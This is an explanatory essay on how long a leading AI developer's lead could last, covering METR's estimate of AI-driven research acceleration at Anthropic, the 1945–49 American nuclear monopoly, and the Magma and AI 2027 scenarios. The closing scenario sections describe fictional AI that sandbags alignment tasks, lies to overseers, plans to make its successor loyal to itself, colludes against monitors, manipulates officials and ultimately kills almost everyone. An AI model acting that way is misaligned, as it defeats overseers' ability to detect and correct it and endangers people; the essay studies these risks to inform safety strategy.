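A lead could last longer if the leader's AI accelerated its research more than rivals' AI accelerated theirs. The most detailed outside evidence of such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

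METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

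The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

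Faster progress doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent across the industry in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

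Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That is a sensible reason for a company protecting its lead, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders would need that figure to know whether the company was using its lead to work on safety.

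Outside review changed the picture of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

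### Why rivals can't simply hire more people

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each supplied half of the old rate of progress, and only algorithmic progress speeds up. To double the total rate, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old rate, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

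Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she gives a range of four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, starts from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merge each day and concludes only that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues dispute even that.

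Cotra compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes for everyone else, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If so, a rival without comparable AI has no obvious way to keep up. But the companies at the top of the index have comparable AI, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within about a week. So far, there is little sign in the public scores that faster research is moving one American company further ahead of the others.

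### What happens to a three-month lead

Take a leader three months ahead of its rival, and count progress in months of work at the old speed. The rival starts at 0 and the leader at 3. In the simplest case, AI doubles a developer's speed at once and the speed then stays constant. After six months, the positions are:

| | Leader | Rival | Gap | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position |
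|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 15 | 6 | 9 | 9 months |
| Both double their speed at once | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 months |
| The rival doubles its speed three months later | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead triples in six months, and the rival then needs nine months to reach the leader's current position. The published lag, which is a backward-looking estimate, would be only 4.5 months, because the leader passed the rival's current position a month and a half into the six-month period.

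If the leader and its rival both start working twice as fast, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks, because the rival needs half as long to do the same work. The leader can still do as much safety research in that time if AI speeds it up equally, but the shorter lead seriously limits work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a model behaves over several weeks of use or persuading a government to act.

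The last row applies if a developer speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The rival reaches that level three months after the leader and then follows the same path, so the lead stays at three months while the gap in capability doubles. For those three months, the leader has AI that accelerates research and the rival doesn't.

A leader can change which row it is in. If it sells the model that doubled its own research speed, its rivals can use that model for their research too, and a lead that was growing starts to shrink. The nine-month lead in the second row also depends on the rival staying slow. If the leader pauses at that point to work on safety and the rival then doubles its speed, the lead lasts only four and a half months.

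## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That four-year lead was far longer than any recent lead in AI, and historians know a great deal about how American officials argued over what to do with it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period for lessons about AI, partly because influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up the monopoly.

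In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed President Truman on the atomic bomb. His *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) predicted that no other nation could match the United States for some years, but that the United States almost certainly couldn't keep its lead indefinitely.

The United States had built the bomb to get it before Germany did. Stimson later recalled that American officials had believed in 1941 and 1942 that the Germans were ahead. In fact the German programme never got far, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. The surrender removed the original reason for the race, but the war with Japan continued, and the government had to decide whether to use the bomb there.

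### Using or revealing the bomb

On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton described a government committee's conclusions about the atomic bomb to scientists at a Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, his briefing prompted a flurry of activity. Nine days later seven of the scientists, led by James Franck, completed a secret report.

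*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States couldn't make itself safe by staying ahead in nuclear weapons. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would probably find uranium. A bigger stockpile wouldn't help much either, because a rival that feared being outgunned would have a stronger reason to strike first. The arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even.

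The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an agreement to control the bomb was possible. If it was possible, a surprise attack could destroy the trust it required, so the report recommended first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was out of reach, even a demonstration might be a mistake. The report argued that the United States needed another five or six years to build a large stockpile, and that its lead would grow while rivals did not know whether a bomb would work at all.

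Karnofsky's warning about impressive AI demonstrations rests on the same reasoning. But Franck and colleagues acknowledged that staying silent also had drawbacks. Congress might not pay for research on a weapon that nobody had seen, leaks might start the race anyway, and secret work would make other countries suspicious. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was already passing information to the Soviet Union, which therefore had to guess less than the Chicago scientists supposed.

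A panel of four physicists advising the government disagreed with Franck's committee. In Compton's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve international prospects, because preventing war mattered more than eliminating one weapon. The four also said they had no special competence in politics. They gave most weight to ending the war with Japan, while Franck's committee was looking ten years ahead.

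Franck and colleagues correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A demonstration on a barren island might not have prevented this. A successful one would have done less damage to trust in the United States, but it would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked.

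### Trading the lead for control

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill, without success, to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and negotiate controls. The idea became respectable after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the consultants, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the technical ideas.

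*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious solution of a ban enforced by inspectors. It pointed out that producing fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves nearly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out a country's intentions. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors. They couldn't search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them, and few good scientists would want such a dreary job. Countries that suspected each other would also be tempted to cheat first.

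Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to make violations easier to recognise. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a nation would break the rules, whatever its purpose, so finding one would be enough to warn other countries. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could respond.

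The plan relied on the physical fact that nobody could produce atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. It also relied on a much shakier idea, denaturing, which meant mixing other isotopes into nuclear fuel so that countries could use it for power but not easily for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised denaturing as impractical, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

For the United States, international control meant giving up part of its lead. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might cut the time another country needed to build a bomb from five years to four. Later stages would give up more of the lead, because the Authority would have plants around the world that a country could seize. The American negotiator estimated that June that a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, compared with several years if it started from nothing.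 In effect, the United States would exchange a temporary lead of several years for about one year of warning.

Barnard and colleagues thought this worthwhile because other countries would probably catch up within five to twenty years anyway. They also tried to protect the United States in case the plan collapsed halfway. The country would still have plants on its own soil, and they did not specify when it would have to stop making bombs.

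That negotiator was Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs only once the controls were working. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium.

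Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources early and the United States could then walk away having given up little. Barnard and colleagues had already put uranium first and bombs last, but Baruch's insistence on punishment made the imbalance more threatening. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

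Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations, but the veto probably mattered little. The real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a veto couldn't stop other countries from going to war. Acheson and Wallace both raised this objection at the time.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order:

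| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
| Uranium mining | The authority | Largely private industry, under supervision | National governments |
| Response to violations | Early warning, so that other countries can act | Punishment that no country can veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
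| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stage, on a date left open | Once the controls work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

In July Gromyko argued that inspection was overrated and couldn't guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November Stalin had approved a call for international inspection bodies, because the Soviet position looked weak without them. The American and Soviet governments had moved closer on inspection, but each still wanted the other to take the first big risk.

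At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't pass the Security Council against a Soviet veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

American officials also considered restraint without a treaty. In 1945 Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, and Bush, the government's leading science administrator, suggested that the country voluntarily ensure its nuclear material could not be used in bombs without a period of preparation. In October 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman analysed an immediate halt to bomb production. As *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) recounts, he warned that if the government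 drew great attention to the halt and later resumed production, it would seriously damage international relations. A company that announces a pause in AI development could face a similar problem when it resumes.

### Could a deal have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even if both governments had handled them better. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors, and he doesn't appear to have feared the bomb or an arms race very much. Many American officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the soldiers they were sending home. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

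Some historians are more open to the possibility of a different outcome. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. He also thinks American decisions, such as ending wartime aid, may have made the Soviet leadership more inclined to act alone. Shane Maddock doubts that Baruch and his team were seriously committed to a deal. If he is right, the talks never showed how Stalin would have responded to a fairer offer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about decisions in Moscow than in Washington, so confident claims about what Stalin would have refused deserve some caution.

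*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on the plan's lessons for superintelligent AI, dates the end of the opportunity to the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Stalin's crash programme suggests that the opportunity had already ended, or nearly ended, when Baruch presented the plan.

The American lead itself made international control harder to negotiate. When only one side has the weapon, any exchange carried out in stages leaves one side exposed at some point. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal strength would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. The bomb also gave the United States less bargaining power than some officials expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up international control in late 1945 after finding that the monopoly wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviet Union.

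### Preventive war

If the Soviet Union wouldn't accept controls, the United States could try to stop its nuclear programme by force. A listener later recalled a speech in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that war between two nuclear powers would come sooner or later and would be far worse than either world war, so the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Several American generals also favoured using force.

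Just after the monopoly ended, Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that American superiority would probably never be greater, and that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry no matter how many more the United States had.

Russell's argument has the same form as Karnofsky's rule for deploying a risky AI, and it depends just as much on how likely the later disaster is. Russell treated a war between the two powers as certain, but no such war happened.

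The United States also lacked the means. In January 1946 military planners wanted 196 atomic bombs for an attack on 17 Soviet cities. The country had about seven at the end of that year, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. These numbers were kept secret even from the planners, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were. The air force also didn't know where many of its targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that even a limited strike would have led to a general war in which Soviet troops occupied much of Europe for at least a year and millions of people died. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage also depend on finding the right targets and preventing escalation.

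*Historical Trends on Preemption* puts more weight on a strong American aversion to starting wars. Gentile, writing about postwar military planning, finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread but its supporters were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first. The public was also tired of war, and many officials thought they could contain the Soviet Union by other means.

Overconfidence may have helped keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years had little reason to attack in 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike could have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed by the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. The same overconfidence made a treaty seem less urgent, so a more accurate forecast could have strengthened the case for either a strike or a treaty.

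### Forecasts and spies

Some people did predict the end of the monopoly accurately:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the monopoly would end |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | Within four years, so by 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration, so 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually in twenty years, so about 1965 |
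| Barnard and colleagues | March 1946 | In five to twenty years, so 1951 to 1966 |
| The "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |

The first Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. According to Holloway, this was several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, but twenty months later than the Soviet government's own target.

Groves's forecast was the worst and the most influential. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry to build a bomb and that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium. By December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. The buying programme was secret, so he didn't give this reason in public, and few people could challenge it. His security rules also kept Bush, Conant and other sceptics from arguing their case. Many people trusted his forecast because they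 assumed he knew things they didn't.

A simple check of public information might have shown that the Soviet Union, though ruined by war, could afford a bomb if its leader wanted one badly enough. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

Spies sped up the Soviet bomb project. Fuchs and others supplied technical details, and Stalin decided that his scientists should copy the American process. According to a Wilson Center paper on Soviet espionage, only Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, and a few colleagues could judge what the spies sent. Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. Perfect security might therefore have extended the monopoly by two or three years, but it would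 still have ended long before the twenty years Groves had predicted.

The Americans also published useful information themselves. In August 1945 the government released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to define what scientists could discuss in public, and wrongly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had a passage about an unexpected reactor problem removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

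### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some hope from the episode. Within a year of Hiroshima, the American government had officially proposed handing the most dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international body, which would have sounded absurd before the war. But many of the proposal's powerful backers cared little about it and dropped it when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn how politics works and to build broad coalitions. They also want governments to hear from several independent experts, so that nobody can use secrecy to win an argument as Groves did.

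The comparison with AI is weakest on safety. A bomb has no aims of its own, so the United States never had to choose between staying ahead and working on a safety problem like misalignment. The episode shows how a leader may treat its rivals, but offers little evidence about whether it would slow down to make its own technology safe.

The nuclear monopoly also belonged to a state, which could offer a treaty, threaten a war and keep its technology off the market without losing customers. An AI company can share safety techniques or delay a model, but a deal between the United States and China, for example, would need their governments. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that those governments would find AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because more people can build it and it has many more civilian uses. They would also agree less about the danger than governments did after Hiroshima, which had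 shown everyone what the bomb could do.

Coming second may also matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, extra bombs add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could become reasonably safe without overtaking the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

Finally, the four-year monopoly gave American officials time to work slowly. A three-month lead that began at Hiroshima would have ended in early November 1945, the month Bush gave Byrnes his first detailed plan for international control. A six-month lead would have ended in February 1946, while Lilienthal's consultants were still touring the bomb plants and writing their report.

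## Two scenarios of a company in the lead: Magma and OpenBrain

The nuclear monopoly offers little evidence about how a leader would weigh speed against the safety of its own technology, and AI companies have only begun to face that choice. Some researchers have therefore explored it through fictional companies. Magma is a well-meaning company with a fairly long lead and a plan for using it. A different group invented OpenBrain, which has a shorter lead, a nervous government behind it and a system its staff no longer understand.

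### Magma's position

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes Magma, a company whose name he borrowed from Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most of the work of advancing science and technology. It expects to have between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky calls this kind of exercise a nearcast because it assumes that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's.

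In a longer companion to his minefield essay, Karnofsky asks what Magma should do with that time. He adds a second imaginary organisation, the International AI Agency (IAIA), which tracks powerful AI projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body that governments create by treaty. He mostly pictures it relying on its reputation, because it employs leading experts whose advice governments usually follow.

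The story has three phases. In the first, Magma hasn't finished its system or can't be confident that the system is safe to use. In the second, Magma has powerful, safe AI, but reckless developers may still deploy unsafe AI. By the third, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere, and the main danger comes from people who use obedient AI to seize power. Magma's lead has to last through the first phase. After that, Magma can use its own AI to stay ahead, so the story may last well over two years.

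Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both do what is best for humanity and that they trust each other. This lets him explore more strategies, but it makes Magma's task easier than a real company's would be.

### Magma's six kinds of action

In the first phase, Magma spends most of its effort on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. It rewards good behaviour more accurately, searches for situations in which its AI misbehaves, and uses some AI systems to check others. Companies already know many of these methods, so Karnofsky thinks a lot depends on how much they are willing to invest in them. The checks could fail if the AI systems collude, and a method that works on one system may fail on a more capable one.

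Karnofsky hopes that even a small chance of catching deception, combined with heavy penalties, would discourage it. Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland, who examined Magma's plan soon afterwards, doubt this. In their example, supervisors think they catch half of a certain kind of deception and double the penalty to compensate, but they catch only 5 per cent. Suppose undetected deception gains the AI 1 point and detected deception loses it 2. The supervisors expect deception to lose the AI half a point on average, but it gains the AI 0.85. They would need a penalty of more than 19 points to deter it, which could discourage the AI from doing useful work at all if they sometimes punished honest behaviour by mistake.

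Threat assessment also starts in the first phase. Magma measures how dangerous its systems are and shares the findings with other developers and governments. It might put an AI in a simulated world where the AI has a chance to take over. Karnofsky suggests that Magma promise to spend $10 million running the simulation whatever the AI does, and then shut it down. A misaligned AI would then have something to gain by revealing itself. Lifland doubts that this would work on a very advanced AI, which might behave well hoping that a later system would win a much larger prize. So if the test finds nothing alarming, Magma could be encouraged to hurry when it shouldn't. An alarming result could also serve as an advertisement for the system's capabilities.

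To avoid a race, Magma offers its rivals deals during the first phase, such as joint work, a merger or shares in Magma. A rival that owns part of Magma has less to lose if Magma wins, which corresponds to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Karnofsky expects such deals to become easier once it is clear who is ahead, though they would have to comply with competition law.

Siegmann and Lifland suggest going further, with an agreement to deploy whichever system proves safest, whoever built it. They imagine one company with a 10 per cent chance of building a well-aligned AI and another with a 4 per cent chance. The first company will probably fail, so good tests will usually lower its estimate of its own chance. They expect that estimate to fall below 4 per cent in more than half of cases, and the company should then prefer to let the other one try. But they guess that helping other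 developers and negotiating such agreements could take from 1 to 36 months, even in the most favourable scenarios, and Magma has between 6 and 24 months.

Magma shares information selectively throughout. It publishes safety techniques, guards its weights, and shares some findings only with other careful developers. These findings might include evidence of danger that also reveals how capable its systems are. Magma needs legal agreements for this sharing before the crisis comes, and a way to decide which developers are careful. If it misjudges a partner, it may help a reckless developer catch up. Its security also has to stop both hackers from breaking in and its own untested AI from escaping.

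IAIA does most of the global monitoring. In the first phase it watches AI projects, usually with their permission, and puts pressure on those that take too few precautions. Chip suppliers might favour companies it endorses. Once safe and powerful AI exists, IAIA can use it to detect violations. If a dangerous deployment is close and persuasion has failed, IAIA asks governments to stop it by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and military threats. Karnofsky warns that a government might respond by rushing to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do, much as Stalin reacted to Hiroshima.

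Defensive deployment has to wait until the second phase, when it becomes urgent. Magma's AI repairs security holes, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later did, and looks for signs that misaligned AI is operating. It also competes with dangerous systems for money and allies, and helps align its own successors. Meanwhile, Magma keeps making its AI more capable so that its safe systems stay ahead of everyone else's.

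This can go wrong if attack is much easier than defence, because safe AI might then have several times the resources of dangerous AI and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Magma's need to stay ahead could also push it into building a system that its alignment methods can't handle. Karnofsky can imagine Magma taking a real risk of deploying a misaligned AI, as a last resort, because others are about to deploy something worse.

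### Two forecasts for Magma

Siegmann and Lifland each estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. Siegmann put it at 56 per cent and Lifland at 25 per cent. They said that after a few months of full-time thought, Siegmann's estimate might end up between 42 and 78 per cent and Lifland's between 10 and 50 per cent. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's figure was around 50 per cent.

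Siegmann and Lifland disagree partly about what Magma has to achieve. Siegmann assumes, for simplicity, that it is enough for AI to do what its developers intend. Lifland is more than 95 per cent confident that Magma would eventually need something harder, an AI with values so good that people could safely hand it control of the future. He thinks attack is probably easier than defence, so he doubts that Magma could hold off other dangerous systems for more than a few years.

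Lifland sees four main ways to build such an AI. He gives 10 per cent to an unforeseen theoretical insight and 5 per cent each to a fundamental theory of how intelligent agents work, practical methods that happen to be good enough, and understanding an AI's internal workings well enough to redirect its aims.

Siegmann starts with a 10 to 60 per cent chance that the AI will follow its developers' intentions without months of extra work. If it doesn't, she gives Magma a 50 per cent chance of having useful AI assistants. With them it avoids misalignment 50 to 90 per cent of the time, and without them 10 per cent of the time. The middle of each range gives

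0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61,

slightly more than the 56 per cent that her full model produced. Without the chance that alignment turns out to be easy, the result would be 40 per cent. That possibility, which has no counterpart in Lifland's list, explains more than half of the distance between this calculation and his 25 per cent.

Neither Lifland nor Siegmann expected a doubling of effort to help much. To estimate its effect, they imagined the reverse, in which half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland thought this would lower Magma's chance of success by about 3 per cent, from 25 per cent to about 24.3, with a range of 0.5 to 10 per cent for the reduction. Siegmann expected a reduction of only 0.4 per cent, from 56 per cent to about 55.8, with a range of 0.1 to 2 per cent. Lifland thought that success depended mostly on how hard alignment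 turns out to be, which nobody controls. Siegmann thought the number of people was probably either far too small or far larger than necessary.

Karnofsky is more hopeful that taking the danger seriously would reduce it. The forecasts don't show whether he is right, because they are rough personal guesses and concern the number of people at work, not what Magma would gain by leaving a dangerous system switched off. Siegmann and Lifland themselves thought tests would be more valuable if Magma could act on the results, for instance by waiting another five months or letting a safer rival go first.

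### OpenBrain's lead and the warning signs

Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed story about a company that has a lead and mostly uses it to go faster. It follows the fictional American company OpenBrain month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

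OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of other companies and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, officially because of the danger, but also because it wants to use the model for its own research. The company's security is good enough to stop criminals but not a determined government.

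In February China steals Agent-2. The thieves use an insider's access to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. By August 2027 it is two months behind and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

In June OpenBrain's AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 10, and in August by 25, so the two-month gap amounts to roughly three years of work at the old speed. But the safety team's checks haven't sped up to match. Even in April, humans needed several days to check what Agent-3 did in one day.

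In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do those tasks badly. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking over, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the tools are known to raise false alarms. OpenBrain therefore faces the ambiguity Karnofsky described, and Agent-4 already handles the company's cybersecurity.

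The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is close behind. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. In the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

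### The two endings

The story splits into two versions at this vote. In both, the committee has the same evidence and votes 6–4, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

In the race ending, it votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which persuades officials to trust it with more and more. China, now three months behind and frightened of its own AI as well as America's, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when he is winning, and he turns China down.

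By 2029 American and Chinese AI systems are running an arms build-up. They negotiate a peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves, and both countries hand over power to a new AI that the two systems designed together. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate and brings in dozens of outside experts, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research and catch them telling contradictory lies. This finally gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

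OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in ordinary English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without revealing its plans. The safer design slows research: Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By January 2028, however, researchers have used Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor.

America eventually wins the contest with China, and humans survive. A small committee of executives and officials controls superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up that power. In the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the sequel, describe the original's two endings more bleakly, as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

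### Where OpenBrain's lead went

DeepCent's position changes several times:

| Time in the story | DeepCent's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months behind | Limits on chip imports and little government support |
| August to October 2027 | 2 months behind | It has the stolen model but too few chips |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months behind | OpenBrain continues at nearly full speed |
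| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | OpenBrain has spent the autumn on a safer, weaker model |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | OpenBrain has taken over most of its American rivals' chips |

The theft eliminates the largest part of OpenBrain's lead without improving safety. The company could have prevented it only by prioritizing security much earlier, before its models seemed valuable enough to justify the expense and inconvenience.

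Between April and August 2027, OpenBrain passes up several chances to slow down, when it would have less powerful AI to investigate and more time to investigate it than it has later. In April, its safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 is honest or has learned to lie better, yet the company uses Agent-3 to build a more capable AI. In May, under new security rules, it dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. In July, its American rivals ask for regulation to slow it down, but OpenBrain has the president's support. In August, China shows interest in an arms-control treaty, but no treaty results.

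By October OpenBrain is like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model that is so far ahead of safety research that slowing down no longer seems worthwhile. In the slowdown ending it slows down anyway, but its alignment work takes about three months, which uses up its whole two-month lead. OpenBrain recovers only because the president uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five American competitors and sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

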